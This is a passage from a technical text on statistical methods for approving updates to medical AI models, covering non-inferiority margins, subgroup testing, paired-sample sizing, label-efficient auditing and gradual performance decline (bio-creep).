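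Net benefit also combines sensitivity and specificity into a single M1. Google's mammography software was 10.9 percentage points more sensitive than the first human reader but 0.9 points less specific. If 5 women in 1,000 have cancer, the software finds about 5.4 more cancers per 10,000 women and raises about 90 more false alarms. If 162 false alarms offset one detected cancer, those 90 offset about 0.6 cancers, so the net gain is about 4.9 cancers and half of that is about 2.4. A proper M1 would be smaller because it would use the lower confidence limit.

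### The case against testing net benefit

Some of the people who developed net benefit oppose significance tests on it. Vickers, Van Calster and colleagues (2023) argue in *Decision curve analysis* that someone who has to decide now should take the option with the highest expected benefit, however uncertain the estimate. In their analogy, a traveller takes the bus with an estimated 70% chance of reaching the station on time over one with a 67% chance, even though the difference is far from significant.

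They also show how many patients a test would need. In their example, a study of 600 patients with a threshold of 10%, a model for prostate biopsy spares the equivalent of 9 men in 100 an unnecessary biopsy, but the difference from biopsying everyone is not quite significant (p = 0.058). Reasonable power would require four or five times as many patients, and comparing two similar models would require 10,000 to 12,000. At a threshold of 5%, it would require millions.

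This argument is persuasive for a hospital choosing between two models on unbiased data, but weaker for an update that a developer submits for approval. The developer has usually picked the candidate because it scored well, so its estimate is likely to be too high, and Sunaryono's results show how often small apparent gains disappear on new data. Choosing the model with the higher estimate would also approve a slightly worse candidate nearly half the time, at every update. The argument still implies that when a candidate fails a test on net benefit, the right response is often to collect more data rather than conclude that it is worse.

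### Disputed weights and hidden groups

The more familiar objection is that nobody agrees on the exchange rate. But a margin in points also implies a rate, as the equal 5-point margins for sensitivity and specificity did, so leaving it unstated only hides the disagreement. The developer often doesn't have to settle on one rate. *Clinical setting-dependent diagnostic accuracy of artificial intelligence and store-and-forward diabetic retinopathy screening*, a 2026 review of screening for diabetic eye disease, uses both 10 and 20. For an update, the developer can run the test at the lowest and highest plausible rates. If both models keep their cut-offs and the candidate passes at both rates with the same δ, it also passes at every rate in between.

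The candidate that misses 5 more cases and avoids 250 false alarms breaks even at a rate of 50 false alarms per missed case. For mammography, estimates from practice ranged from 66 to 227, so the candidate is worse at every rate in the range and the decision doesn't depend on which estimate is right. If the plausible range were 20 to 100, the evidence on accuracy could not settle the decision, and someone would have to choose whose values to use.

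Differences between patients and clinics are harder to handle because one approved version often serves all of them. A clinic with 10% prevalence and a screening programme with 0.5% can both be right to reach opposite conclusions about the same update. Approval could require the candidate to pass at both prevalences, or cover only the setting where it passed.

A single number can also hide harm to one group. All three tests in the Maryland study identified the organism in 241 of 273 blood cultures, or 88%. For yeast infections the figures were 7, 8 and 10 out of 11. Smith and colleagues left yeast out of the weighted comparison because there were so few samples, so the weights could not reflect the largest difference between the tests. An update can also gain net benefit overall by sparing many healthy people a false alarm while missing more cancers in younger women. Publishing the counts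 of each error for each group would reveal this harm, but preventing it requires a separate margin for each group, or a rule that combines superiority on one measure with non-inferiority on the others.

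## Several measures and subgroups at once

A developer can test each measure separately against its own margin instead of combining errors into net benefit. If the test covered only sensitivity, a developer could pass it by lowering the cut-off, since a model that flagged everybody would have 100% sensitivity. The newer tuberculosis software would have passed such a test at its old cut-off despite losing almost 23 points of specificity. For this reason, studies meant to confirm a diagnostic test's accuracy normally require success on both sensitivity and specificity, according to *A multiple testing framework for diagnostic accuracy studies with co-primary endpoints* (2019). A measure can also improve on average while getting worse for one group of patients.

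### The acceptability rule

Feng, Emerson and Simon (2021), in *Approval policies for modifications to machine learning-based software as a medical device*, propose a rule for several endpoints. A candidate may replace the reference model if

- on every endpoint, its performance is no more than the margin below the reference model's, and
- on at least one endpoint, its performance is better.

These conditions concern the models' true performance, so a developer has to demonstrate them with non-inferiority tests on all the endpoints and a superiority test on at least one. Each endpoint can have its own margin. The margin can also depend on the reference model, so it could be narrower when that model's sensitivity is already close to 100%.

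Feng and colleagues illustrate the rule with three candidates plotted against a reference model on ROC curves. The table lists invented numbers for these three candidates and a fourth. The margin is 0.05 on both endpoints, and the AUCs assume that scores follow normal distributions with equal spread in cases and non-cases.

| Model | Sensitivity | Specificity | AUC | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
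| Reference | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.91 | |
| Candidate 1 | 0.95 | 0.70 | 0.94 | Fails: specificity drops by 0.10 |
| Candidate 2 | 0.90 | 0.78 | 0.93 | Passes |
| Candidate 3 | 0.82 | 0.78 | 0.88 | Fails: better on neither endpoint |
| Candidate 4 | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.89 | Passes |

Candidate 1 is on the best curve but fails because its chosen cut-off would give too many healthy people a false alarm. Its developer could fix this without retraining by raising the cut-off until specificity is back to 0.80. Sensitivity would then be about 0.91, and the candidate would pass.

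Candidate 4 shows the rule's weakness. Its curve is worse than the reference model's, but the rule lets a one-point gain in specificity offset a four-point loss in sensitivity. The tuberculosis software could have passed in a similar way. At the cut-off of 0.480, it was better than the old version on neither endpoint. Its results at the two cut-offs suggest that a cut-off slightly below 0.480 would have found one more of the 280 cases, with specificity about 4 points below the old version's. On the estimates alone, that would pass with a 5-point margin.

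The requirement that an update be better on something is meant to discourage changes like those Feng and colleagues describe, in which manufacturers altered products to hinder competitors, extend patents or sell a supposedly improved version. But, like a superiority test, it also blocks an equally accurate model that is cheaper to run, unless cost or speed is an endpoint.

It also complicates the statistics, because success on any one endpoint is enough. FDA's *Multiple Endpoints in Clinical Trials* (2022) puts the chance of at least one false success in a drug trial at about 5% with two independent endpoints, 7% with three and 22% with ten, when each is tested at 2.5%. A candidate exactly as good as the reference model would therefore often appear better on at least one endpoint, unless the developer used a stricter level for each superiority test or named the endpoint in advance.

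### Two permitted steps can end in a worse model

The acceptability rule is not transitive. If B may replace A and C may replace B, C is not necessarily an acceptable replacement for A. Candidate 4 can serve as B.

| Model | Sensitivity | Specificity | Change from the previous model |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.85 | 0.80 | |
| B | 0.81 | 0.81 | −0.04 and +0.01 |
| C | 0.82 | 0.77 | +0.01 and −0.04 |

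Both steps are within the 0.05 margin, and each improves one endpoint, but C is 0.03 worse than A on both. C would fail a direct comparison with A because it improves neither endpoint. If the same two steps happen again, sensitivity falls to 0.79 and specificity to 0.74, both 0.06 below A and outside the margin.

Moving from A to B is worthwhile only if a point of sensitivity is worth at most a quarter of a point of specificity, and moving from B to C is worthwhile only if it is worth at least four points. Nobody with consistent values would approve both steps in the same population, but the rule permits both because it doesn't fix the relative value of sensitivity and specificity. A developer could prevent this by also requiring that net benefit never falls, calculated with a fixed prevalence and a fixed exchange rate between false negatives and false positives. A model that is worse than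 the starting model on both endpoints has a lower net benefit at any exchange rate, so no series of updates that meet this requirement could lead to it.

In the first version of *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device* (2019), Feng and colleagues simulated a developer whose candidates were alternately worse in sensitivity and in specificity. Each candidate lost half the margin on one endpoint and gained a quarter of it on the other. When each candidate only had to be acceptable relative to the last approved model, sensitivity and specificity both fell from about 0.79 to about 0.72. Approval policies designed to limit this form of bio-creep also compare candidates with older versions.

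### An average can hide a loss in one group

Suppose an update to mammography software raises sensitivity by 4 percentage points in women over 50, who have 90% of all cancers, and lowers it by 10 points in younger women. Overall sensitivity rises by 2.6 points, so the update could pass a non-inferiority test that uses only the overall figure.

Errors in different groups can also cancel out. *Why decision curves go above or below treat-all and treat-none* (2026) describes a model that is at least as good as treating everybody or treating nobody across the whole population. But it is worse than treating nobody among men, whose risk it overstates, and worse than treating everybody among women, whose risk it understates. Its predictions are still correct on average.

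*When Is a Conformal Guarantee Fair?* (2026) found the same pattern in forecasts of the course of Alzheimer's disease. The models used conformal prediction, which gives each forecast a range meant to contain the true value in a set share of cases. The ranges met their target overall, but in 57 of 68 combinations of patient group, model and target they fell short for high-risk patients. Groups defined by clinical risk were 6.1 percentage points below target on average. Groups defined by sex, age, education or race were on target on average, but the ranges fell about 5 points short for people aged 80 or over and up to 9 points short for people with little education. A developer who checks only the usual demographic groups could therefore miss the largest shortfalls.

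Feng and colleagues' framework can treat sensitivity in younger women as another endpoint. Each added endpoint makes the first condition of their rule stricter and the second easier to meet. Ten groups and two measures give 20 endpoints, and a candidate could pass despite being 4 points worse on 19 of them, because it is better on the last. It would be safer to require non-inferiority in every group and to name in advance an overall measure that must improve or hold steady. Zhang and colleagues point out that a model can pass in every group and still be worse on average, so a developer who wants to rule that out must also test the average.

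### Testing every group at the full error level

When the candidate has to pass a non-inferiority test in every group, each test can use the full 5% significance level, whether or not the groups overlap. People who run many tests usually make each one stricter, because every extra test adds another chance of a false positive. The intersection-union principle makes that correction unnecessary here. The null hypothesis for the whole update is that the candidate is unacceptably worse in at least one group. If that is true, the candidate can be released only if it passes in that group, and the chance of that is at most 5%. Requiring it to pass in the other groups as well cannot raise that chance. The same argument applies to sensitivity and specificity when both have to pass.

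Zhang and colleagues checked this in a simulation with 512 test cases per group. On each case the candidate scored either 0.2 higher or 0.2 lower than the reference model. In the harmful scenario, the candidate was worse by 0.022 in one group, just over the margin of 0.02, and better by 0.08 in all the others. With 32 groups its average gain was about 0.077, so it would have looked like an excellent update on its overall score. In the acceptable scenario, the candidate was better by 0.01 in every group.

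| Number of groups | Harmful candidate released: no detected harm | Harmful candidate released: estimates within the margin | Harmful candidate released: non-inferiority | Acceptable candidate released: non-inferiority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 92.7% | 41.2% | 2.9% | 96.0% |
| 8 | 98.9% | 40.6% | 2.6% | 69.4% |
| 32 | 99.7% | 40.9% | 2.6% | 23.9% |

With 32 groups, the "no detected harm" rule released the bad model in 99.7% of trials. The rule got worse as groups were added because Zhang and colleagues applied the usual correction to it, dividing the 5% significance level by the number of groups. With 32 groups, it blocks the update only if harm in at least one group is significant at about 0.16%. The non-inferiority rule released the same model in 2.6% of trials, which is below 5% partly because the loss was slightly larger than the margin.

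The last column shows the drawback of requiring a pass in every group. Each additional group gives a good candidate another chance to fail through bad luck, and with 32 groups, three out of four good updates failed. If the developer had mistakenly divided the 5% by 32 in the non-inferiority test as well, the good candidate would have passed in none of the 20,000 trials. With more data, at 2,048 cases per group, the good candidate passed in practically every trial, even with 32 groups.

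Correlation between groups' results also helps a good candidate pass. In the 32-group simulation, the good candidate's pass rate rose from 24% to 63% when half the test cases shared their random variation across groups, and to 96% when all of them did. A developer who tests a translation model on the same texts in 32 languages could see a similar effect. Separate age groups contain different patients, so a medical developer can expect less help from correlation.

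### Why the old model always stayed

Zhang and colleagues also tried their procedure on real data, images of handwritten digits, with the ten digits as the groups. They trained a small neural network as the reference model, trained it further, and blended the old and new versions into candidates. They used separate data to choose one candidate, then tested it with a margin of 3 percentage points of accuracy for each digit. In five runs the extra training covered only the digits 0 to 4, and in five later runs it covered all ten. None of the ten candidates passed, even though those in the second set averaged about 95.5% accuracy, compared with 94.8% for the reference model.

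The cause was too little data, with only 35 to 37 test images per digit. The test that Zhang and colleagues used assumes only that the score differences lie within a known range, which makes it safe but very demanding. With 36 images, a candidate had to score about 38 points higher than the reference model on a digit to pass, which is impossible when the reference model is already more than 90% accurate. For an observed tie to pass, each digit would need about 6,700 images.

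A test designed for right-or-wrong answers would need fewer images, but these candidates would probably still have failed. If the two models disagreed on 5% of the images, the standard error for one digit would be 3.7 points. Even if both models scored the same on that digit, the lower limit for the difference would be −6.1 points, twice the margin. The runs show that the procedure is safe with little data, but nobody could have used it to improve the model.

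### Should small groups have wider margins?

Medical test sets usually contain few cases from some groups. In *One Size Fits None* (2025), a study of models that predict patients' deaths, one test set contained 359 deaths, 253 among white patients and 106 among all other patients combined. The study found that performance estimates fluctuated widely for the smaller groups.

If a group has 50 true cases and the two models disagree on 10% of them, the standard error for the difference in sensitivity is about 4.5 points. A candidate exactly as good as the reference model would pass a 5-point margin about 30% of the time. An 80% chance of passing would require a margin of about 11 points.

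The argument for a wider margin for the smallest group is that otherwise that group decides whether the update is approved. Rejecting the update keeps everyone on the old model, including the patients in the small group, who might have benefited as much as anyone. An update that is clearly better in all the large groups is also less likely to be much worse in a small one, so it may seem unreasonable to require the same proof from 50 cases as from 5,000.

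This last point is weaker than it looks, because the forecasts in the Alzheimer's study fell short for groups that were rare or had unusually variable outcomes, and results from other patients are least reliable for these groups. The stronger objection is that the margin is supposed to be the loss that patients can accept. If the reference model misses 10% of cancers, an 11-point margin would allow a model that misses almost 21%. A woman with a rare type of cancer has no reason to accept that loss just because her cancer is rare. Zhang and colleagues allow margins to differ between groups, but advise basing them on what a loss means in the application, not on how uncertain the candidate's results are. A margin that widens as the data shrink would also give developers a reason to collect fewer cases from the groups that are hardest to recruit.

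Margins can reasonably differ between subgroups when errors have different consequences. A missed case may do more harm in one group because the disease progresses faster, or a false alarm may do more harm because the follow-up test is riskier. These differences could justify a narrower margin for a small group as easily as a wider one.

If the margin stays the same, there are other ways to handle a small group:

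- The developer can collect extra cases from that group. This is the best solution where archives hold enough of them.
- The regulator can accept a higher error rate for that group. At 20% instead of 5%, the equally good candidate in the example passes 61% of the time, but a candidate that is worse by exactly the margin passes 20% of the time.
- A hospital can keep the reference model for that group and use the candidate for everybody else, if staff can identify the group before running the software.
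- The developer can merge small groups. In *A statistical framework for identifying subgroup vulnerability to predictive multiplicity* (2026), which compares clinical prediction models, all patients with a heart diagnosis gave the clearest result with adequate power, while smaller subdivisions gave uncertain ones. Merging can hide a loss in one of the subdivisions.

Another option is to leave out groups below a minimum size. *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (2026) describes an audit that looks for any group that exceeds a set share of the population and on which a model performs below a required level. Unlike a fixed set of tests, the audit can cover groups that nobody listed in advance. But its null hypothesis is that the model performs well on every such group, so passing means only that the audit detected no failure, as under the "no detected harm" rule.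 The audit can help find groups that need a non-inferiority test, but it can't replace that test.

When there is little evidence for a group, accepting a higher error rate makes that clear. This is more honest than widening the margin, which implies that these patients can tolerate a larger loss.

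## Running the test: paired cases, sample size and the cost of labels

A good update can fail because the test set is too small, as the digit classifiers did. Developers can reduce that risk, without changing the margin, by running the reference model and the candidate on the same stored cases. Drug researchers seldom have this option because they can't, for example, test two drugs separately on the same heart attack.

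### One thousand cancers, scored twice

Suppose a test set contains 1,000 cancers and both models score all of them:

| | Candidate finds it | Candidate misses it |
|---|---|---|
| Reference model finds it | 860 | 40 |
| Reference model misses it | 30 | 70 |

The reference model's sensitivity is 90% and the candidate's is 89%. On 930 of the cancers the models are both right or both wrong, and these cases add nothing to the difference between them. All the information about the difference comes from the 70 discordant cases:

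difference = (30 − 40) / 1,000 = −0.010

standard error = √(40 + 30 − (30 − 40)² / 1,000) / 1,000 = 0.0084

lower limit = −0.010 − 1.96 × 0.0084 = −0.026

With a margin of 0.03, the candidate passes. An analyst who knew only the two percentages might treat them as results from separate groups of 1,000 cancers. The standard error would then be

√(0.90 × 0.10 / 1,000 + 0.89 × 0.11 / 1,000) = 0.0137

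and the lower limit −0.037, so the same candidate would fail. To match the paired result, two separate groups would need about 2,700 cancers each.

Pairing helps more when the two models make more of the same mistakes. *Blinded sample size re-estimation in a comparative diagnostic accuracy study* (Stark, Hesse and colleagues, 2022) gives the range within which the discordance rate should fall. For sensitivities of 90% and 89%, the rate runs from 1%, when the more sensitive model finds every case the other finds, to 18.8%, when the models' errors are unrelated. At 18.8%, the paired standard error is 0.0137, the same as the unpaired one, so pairing gains nothing. An update usually shares most of its training data and design with the model it replaces, so their discordance rate should be nearer the bottom of the range than the rate between software and a clinician.

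Testing language models on the same questions brings a similar gain. Kotawala (2026), in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, made 40 comparisons between five models. The formula for separate samples required a median of 2.15 times as many questions as the paired formula.

### Tests for paired proportions and paired AUCs

McNemar's test, the standard test for paired proportions, compares the two discordant counts. Here it gives (40 − 30)² / 70 = 1.43, or p = 0.23. Like any test for a difference, it can't show non-inferiority, so testers also need the confidence interval for the paired difference.

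The interval in the example is a Wald interval, which is the estimate plus or minus a multiple of its standard error. It is unreliable when there are few discordant cases. If a test set had 20 cancers and the models agreed on all of them, the standard error would be zero and the candidate would pass with any margin. Stark and colleagues recommend Tango's score interval instead, which here runs from −16 to +16 points. With Tango's interval, a candidate that never disagreed with the reference model would still need 73 cancers to pass a 5-point margin.

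McNemar's test also has several versions. Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake (2013), in *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data*, found the exact version too cautious and preferred the mid-p version or the simple large-sample one. The choice can matter in close cases. Kotawala compared two language models on 10,042 questions and found a gap of 0.46 points, with p = 0.049 by the large-sample version and 0.054 by the exact one.

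Two models differ in AUC only through the pairs of one case and one non-case that they rank differently. DeLong's test estimates the standard error of the difference directly from the rankings. The Hanley–McNeil and Obuchowski–McClish methods use formulas that include the correlation between the two models' scores, which makes them useful for planning.

Emir, Can and colleagues (2026) used these two methods in *Sample size and power analysis for ROC AUC differences in diagnostic tests* to calculate how many cases a study needs to detect a difference from an AUC of 0.80. A difference of 0.02 required 909 to 3,709 cases and as many non-cases, while a difference of 0.10 required 36 to 142 of each. Raising the correlation between the tests from 0.3 to 0.8 cut the number by up to 68%. A non-inferiority test with a margin of the same size needs roughly the same numbers if the models are truly equal.

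### Several images per patient, several readers

These formulas assume that the cases are independent, and medical images often are not. If a candidate misses a tumour in one image of a patient, it will probably miss it in the next image too. Ignoring this makes the interval too narrow. The usual correction multiplies the squared standard error by the design effect,

1 + (m − 1) × ICC

where m is the number of images per patient. ICC, the intra-cluster correlation, measures how alike the differences between the models are within one patient.

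Suppose the 1,000 cancers in the example were 1,000 images of 500 patients, with an ICC of 0.6. The design effect is 1.6, which raises the standard error from 0.0084 to 0.0106. The lower limit falls to −0.031, so the candidate now fails with a margin of 0.03.

With the method of Hong and colleagues, a tester can account for correlation within a patient without estimating the ICC. The tester adds up the results for each patient, then measures how much these totals vary between patients. This works for any pattern of correlation, provided that there are many patients and none supplies a large share of the images.

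Even very weak correlation within clusters can greatly increase the sample size needed if the clusters are big. MMLU-Pro, a test for language models, has 12,032 questions in 14 subjects. Kotawala compared two models that were 6.6 points apart and found that 432 independent questions would have been enough to establish the gap. But the gap was concentrated in certain subjects. With an ICC of only 0.036 and about 859 questions per subject, the number needed rose to 13,621, more than the test contains.

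Radiologists are another source of variation. If an update is meant to help them, the test may compare radiologists using the old version with radiologists using the new one. The radiologists in the study are a sample, like the patients, and a different group might have gained more or less from the update. Suppose the effect of the update varies between radiologists with a standard deviation of 3 points. With four radiologists, the standard error is at least 1.5 points however many images they read, so it is practically impossible to show non-inferiority within a 2-point margin.

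Hillis and Schartz (2018), in *Multireader sample size program for diagnostic studies*, provide software for planning multireader studies. It accounts for variation among both readers and cases, using the Obuchowski-Rockette and Dorfman-Berbaum-Metz methods. Hillis and Schartz advise using at least four readers, and preferably more, if the results are to apply to other readers and cases. *Impact of AI on Breast Cancer Detection Rates in Mammography by Radiologists*, a study from Singapore that follows this advice, had 17 readers and 500 cases.

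Cross-validation creates a different kind of dependence. The developer divides one dataset into, for example, ten parts, and trains each model ten times, leaving out a different part each time for testing. The ten results are not independent because the training data overlap. Zeng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Widespread use of invalid statistical tests in biomedical machine learning*, examined 210 studies from leading journals and found that 97% had used tests that ignore this. In their simulations with equally good models, the usual tests found a difference about 19% of the time instead of 5%, and 77% of the time when the developer repeated the whole procedure 30 times. In a non-inferiority test, the same error would lead to the approval of too many bad candidates. Developers can avoid it by comparing two finished models on cases that neither was trained on.

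### How many cancers a margin requires

If the two models are truly equally good, the standard error of the difference is about √(discordance rate / n) for n cancers. An 80% chance of passing requires the margin to be at least 1.96 + 0.84 standard errors, where 1.96 comes from the decision rule and 0.84 gives the 80% power. Solving for n gives

n ≈ (1.96 + 0.84)² × discordance rate / margin²

The table uses the 7% discordance rate from the example and a higher rate of 15%. The last column shows how many people a screening programme would have to include to collect enough cancer cases if 0.5% of those people have the disease.

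| Margin | Cancers needed, 15% discordance | Cancers needed, 7% discordance | People screened, 7% discordance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 470 | 220 | 44,000 |
| 0.03 | 1,310 | 610 | 122,000 |
| 0.02 | 2,940 | 1,370 | 274,000 |
| 0.01 | 11,760 | 5,500 | 1,100,000 |

A disagreement rate of 7% is realistic for breast screening. In *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening*, software replaced the second of two human readers, and pairs of readers settled the disputed cases. Sensitivity was 1.2 percentage points higher with the software (interval −0.7 to 3.2). In a paired study of 723 cancers, an interval that wide implies that the two arrangements disagreed on about 7% of the cancers. The researchers had planned for at least 200 cancers at each of two screening centres, which meant 25,000 women per centre.

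The required sample size depends heavily on the assumption that the models are equally good. If the candidate is truly one point worse, the margin in the formula shrinks by one point, so a 2-point margin needs 5,500 cancers instead of 1,370. If it is one point better, 610 are enough. Developers who expect a gain can plan a much smaller study, but they risk an inconclusive result if the gain was partly luck.

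The discordance rate is also a guess at the planning stage. The protocol *Advanced Restriction Imaging and Reconstruction Technology for Prostate Magnetic Resonance Imaging (ART-Pro)* compares two ways of scanning for prostate cancer and assumes that each will find 5% of all serious cancers that the other misses. This gives a sample size of 145 patients with serious cancer for a margin of 8 percentage points. Stark and colleagues suggest counting the discordant cases partway through and adjusting the sample size. Whoever counts them doesn't look at which test was right, so the adjustment does not raise the type I error.

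Because both sensitivity and specificity have to pass, a study with 80% power for each may have only about 64% power for the pair. In screening, sensitivity determines the size of the study, since a test set with enough cancers to test it also includes thousands of healthy people. When the disease is common, Stark and colleagues divide the power between the two endpoints so that both need the same total number of patients.

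Planners can also use the wrong formula. Rebrova and Gusev (2022), in *Sample Size Calculation for Clinical Trials of Medical Decision Support Systems*, calculate that 1,097 patients are needed to show that one test is non-inferior to another when both are 80% accurate, with a 5-point margin and 90% power. That figure comes from a calculator for two separate groups. If every patient has both tests, it is correct only when the tests' errors are unrelated. If exactly one test is wrong in 10% of patients, about 340 patients would be enough.

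The opposite mistake is more dangerous because it makes the study too small. Many calculators give the sample size for each of two separate groups, and a planner may try to adjust for pairing by multiplying that number by one minus the correlation. Kotawala shows that this gives half the right number with three of five common calculators and formulas. In his example, it gives 515 questions when the study needs 1,028.

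### The temptation to widen the margin

Halving the margin quadruples the number of cancers needed. A 1-point margin requires about ten times as many women as took part in MASAI. With an archive of 300 cancers, a test has 80% power for margins of about 4.3 points or more. A designer who wants a smaller margin can look for more cancers or accept that the test will probably fail. Choosing a 5-point margin avoids both.

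Some studies explicitly base the margin on what their test set can detect. *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026), an audit of decision models, uses a margin of 2 points on accuracy. Its paired intervals extend about one point on each side, and it describes 2 points as the smallest margin that such a comparison can show. The researchers fixed this margin before they saw the data, but with a test set a quarter of the size, the same argument would have justified a margin of 4 points.

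Study designers don't always narrow the margin when the data would allow it. The study of software as a second reader used a 5-point margin for both sensitivity and specificity, although it included 44,879 women without cancer. Its interval for the difference in specificity ran only from 0.0 to 0.6 points, so a 1-point margin would have needed no extra data. The paper acknowledges that the study could have been planned with a smaller margin for specificity.

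Sensitivity can be measured on archived cancers without the tens of thousands of healthy people screened alongside those patients, which is a better way to reduce the number of cases than widening the margin. *Evaluation of single-view contrast-enhanced mammography as novel reading strategy* needed 112 cancers for its 10-point margin, and because 30% of its patients were expected to have cancer, 373 patients were enough. However, an archive may contain a different mix of cancers from the one found where the software will be used.

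### Checking the result as labels arrive

A team that labels cases in batches will want to check after each batch and stop as soon as the candidate passes, but the ordinary test doesn't allow this. If a candidate is worse by exactly the margin, ten evenly spaced checks with the 1.96 rule raise its chance of approval from 2.5% to nearly 10%, because each check gives it another chance to pass by luck.

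Anytime-valid methods keep the type I error rate within its stated level however often the team checks the results. As *Anytime-Valid Inference in Conjoint Experiments* (2026) explains, they rely on a running measure of evidence whose average is at most 1 if the null hypothesis is true. The measure behaves like the money of a gambler who starts with 1 and bets against the null hypothesis at fair odds. The chance that the gambler ever reaches 20 is at most one in 20, so a team that rejects the null hypothesis when the measure reaches 20 has a type I error rate of at most 5%. The same idea gives a confidence sequence, a series of intervals that have a 95% chance of all containing the true value. *Anytime-Valid Inference in Linear Models with Clustered Outcomes* (2026) extends these methods to clustered data.

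A test that allows continuous checking needs more data than a test performed once. On MMLU-Pro, Kotawala found that an anytime-valid test needed about 2.15 times as many questions. *E-values for Adaptive Clinical Trials* (2026) applied the method to an old trial in which 7 of 100 patients died in one group and 1 of 100 in the other. The e-value reached 15.3, below the 40 required for a type I error of 2.5%. A team with a fixed, fully labelled test set should therefore test once. Continuous checking is more useful when labels arrive slowly and a clear result could make most of them unnecessary.

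### DISCERN: labelling only the disagreements

*Pay Only for Disagreement* presents Balachandran's DISCERN, a method that combines continuous checking with the paired design. It relies on the fact that we can measure how often two models disagree without knowing the right answers. If they give different answers on 0.6% of cases, the candidate's accuracy can be at most 0.6 percentage points lower than the approved model's, even if the candidate is wrong every time they differ.

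Both models run on live cases, and DISCERN has two stages:

1. The software counts how often the models disagree and keeps a confidence sequence for the rate. If the upper limit falls below the margin, the candidate passes and nobody has to label anything.
2. Otherwise, people label a random sample of the disagreements. Each label counts in inverse proportion to its chance of selection, so a case with a one-in-four chance counts four times. The candidate passes when the upper limit for its loss is below the margin, and DISCERN raises an alarm when the lower limit is above zero.

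In the sample-size formula, the number of cases needed is proportional to the discordance rate divided by the squared margin. If, in the second stage, people label only the cases on which the models disagree, the number of labels is the number of cases multiplied by the disagreement rate. With 5% disagreement, this would in theory reduce the number of labels by about 95%.

Balachandran tested DISCERN by replaying data through 785 pairs of models. With a margin of 1 point, 56% of the 1,672 audits of acceptable updates ended without any labels. In the 163 audits where the models disagreed too often to finish without labels, the median was 327 labels, compared with 2,906 when people labelled every case and the statistics were otherwise the same. DISCERN also detected 651 of 660 updates that lowered accuracy by 2 points or more, within 5,000 cases. Its confidence sequence missed the true value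 in only one of 4,290 runs, although the method allows for misses in 5% of runs, so it is safe but probably still uses more labels than necessary.

The 56% depends on the updates that Balachandran chose. Most of the acceptable ones were small changes to the last layer of a classifier, such as retraining with a new random seed or storing the weights at lower precision. They typically changed fewer than one answer in a thousand. When he retrained language models more thoroughly, the old and new versions disagreed on up to 31% of cases. The disagreement rate is also only an upper limit on the harm, because an update that changes many answers may be an improvement. Showing this requires labels.

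### Where the label-free pass does not work

The rate at which the two models disagree limits how much overall accuracy can fall, but this limit is much less useful for sensitivity when a disease is rare. At a prevalence of 0.5%, 220 of 44,000 people screened have cancer. If the models disagreed on 0.1% of the people screened, and all 44 of them had cancers that only the candidate missed, sensitivity would fall by 20 percentage points. To guarantee a loss of less than 5 points without labels, the models would have to disagree on fewer than 11 of the 44,000.

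Labelling only the disagreements still helps here. In the example with 1,000 cancers, the difference in sensitivity depends on the 70 discordant cancers and the total number of cancers. Doctors would need to investigate only the people on whom the models disagree, and the total could come from a known prevalence. Balachandran cites an earlier study that cut expert reviews by more than 90% in this way, but its result depended on the assumed prevalence being right.

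DISCERN also requires that two models giving the same answer always receive the same score. This holds for right-or-wrong answers, but not for measures that use the model's confidence, such as calibration, or for AUC. Balachandran offers a version for some measures of this kind that uses the size of the difference between the models' scores instead of the disagreement rate. His guarantees exclude much of what chatbots do, because they do not cover open-ended text judged by another model or a person, or scores based on users' preferences.

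The cases to label also have to be chosen before anyone knows their outcomes. If staff send a case for review because a user complained, the sample contains too many errors and the guarantee no longer holds. A second model may choose which disagreements to label. If it chooses badly, it wastes labels, but the guarantee still holds as long as every disagreement has some minimum chance of selection.

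Finally, the guarantee assumes that the cases don't change over time. In a simulation with sudden bursts of different cases, the confidence sequence missed the true running average in 15.9% of runs instead of at most 5%. When the calculation was restarted every 2,000 cases, it missed in 6.5% of the 2,000-case windows, but each restart discards the evidence collected so far. Hospitals that change their scanners or their mix of patients would also have to choose between using only recent cases and keeping enough cases for the test.

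## Repeated updates and gradual decline

Bio-creep is the build-up of small permitted losses. It happens when each approved candidate becomes the reference model for the next test and nobody compares later candidates with the original.

Suppose a cancer detector starts with a sensitivity of 0.90 and the margin is 0.05. Each of five updates is truly 0.02 worse than the version before it.

| Version | Sensitivity | Loss against the previous version | Loss against the first version | Cancers missed per 1,000 |
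|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.90 | | | 100 |
| Update 1 | 0.88 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 120 |
| Update 2 | 0.86 | 0.02 | 0.04 | 140 |
| Update 3 | 0.84 | 0.02 | 0.06 | 160 |
| Update 4 | 0.82 | 0.02 | 0.08 | 180 |
| Update 5 | 0.80 | 0.02 | 0.10 | 200 |

Suppose an approved model has a sensitivity of 0.90 and each update lowers it by 0.02. If the margin is 0.05 and each update is compared with the version before it, every approval is correct under the rule. After five updates, sensitivity has fallen to 0.80 and the model misses twice as many cancers. If the developer tests each update on 1,000 new cancers, and consecutive versions disagree on 7% of them, each update passes about 95% of the time and all five pass about three times in four. A larger test set would not prevent the decline, because it makes a loss of 0.02 more likely to pass. If each update were compared with the first version instead,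 update 2 would pass less than one time in four and update 3 almost never.

### Bio-creep in drug trials

Fleming (2008), in *Current issues in non-inferiority trials*, blames loose margins for gradual decline. In one of his examples, the standard antibiotic cures 80% of patients, and a trial of 300 patients uses a margin of 15 percentage points. A new drug can pass this trial with an observed cure rate 5.9 points below the standard drug's. A drug that is truly 10 points worse, leaving 30% of patients uncured instead of 20%, passes 18% of the time. He warns that ineffective drugs could reach the market after two or three generations of such trials.

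A real example is a series of drugs for patients with fever and too few white blood cells, who may have a hidden fungal infection. Regulators approved the first drug in the 1970s based on trials with fewer than 100 patients, which gave no reliable evidence of benefit. A later trial found the same success rate, 49%, for the first drug and its successor. The third drug, voriconazole, succeeded in 23.7% of patients, against 30.1% for the second, with an interval for the difference from −12 to −0.1 points. The FDA's advisers rejected this evidence in 2001. With a margin of 15 points, voriconazole would have passed, and a fourth drug could then have been compared with it.

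Heart devices carry a similar risk of gradual decline. *Non-efficacy benefits and non-inferiority margins*, a review of cardiology trials, found that trials comparing stents or heart valves from different manufacturers often allowed relative margins above 1.5. If each of three new generations had 1.5 times as many failures as the one before, the third would have almost 3.4 times as many as the original device.

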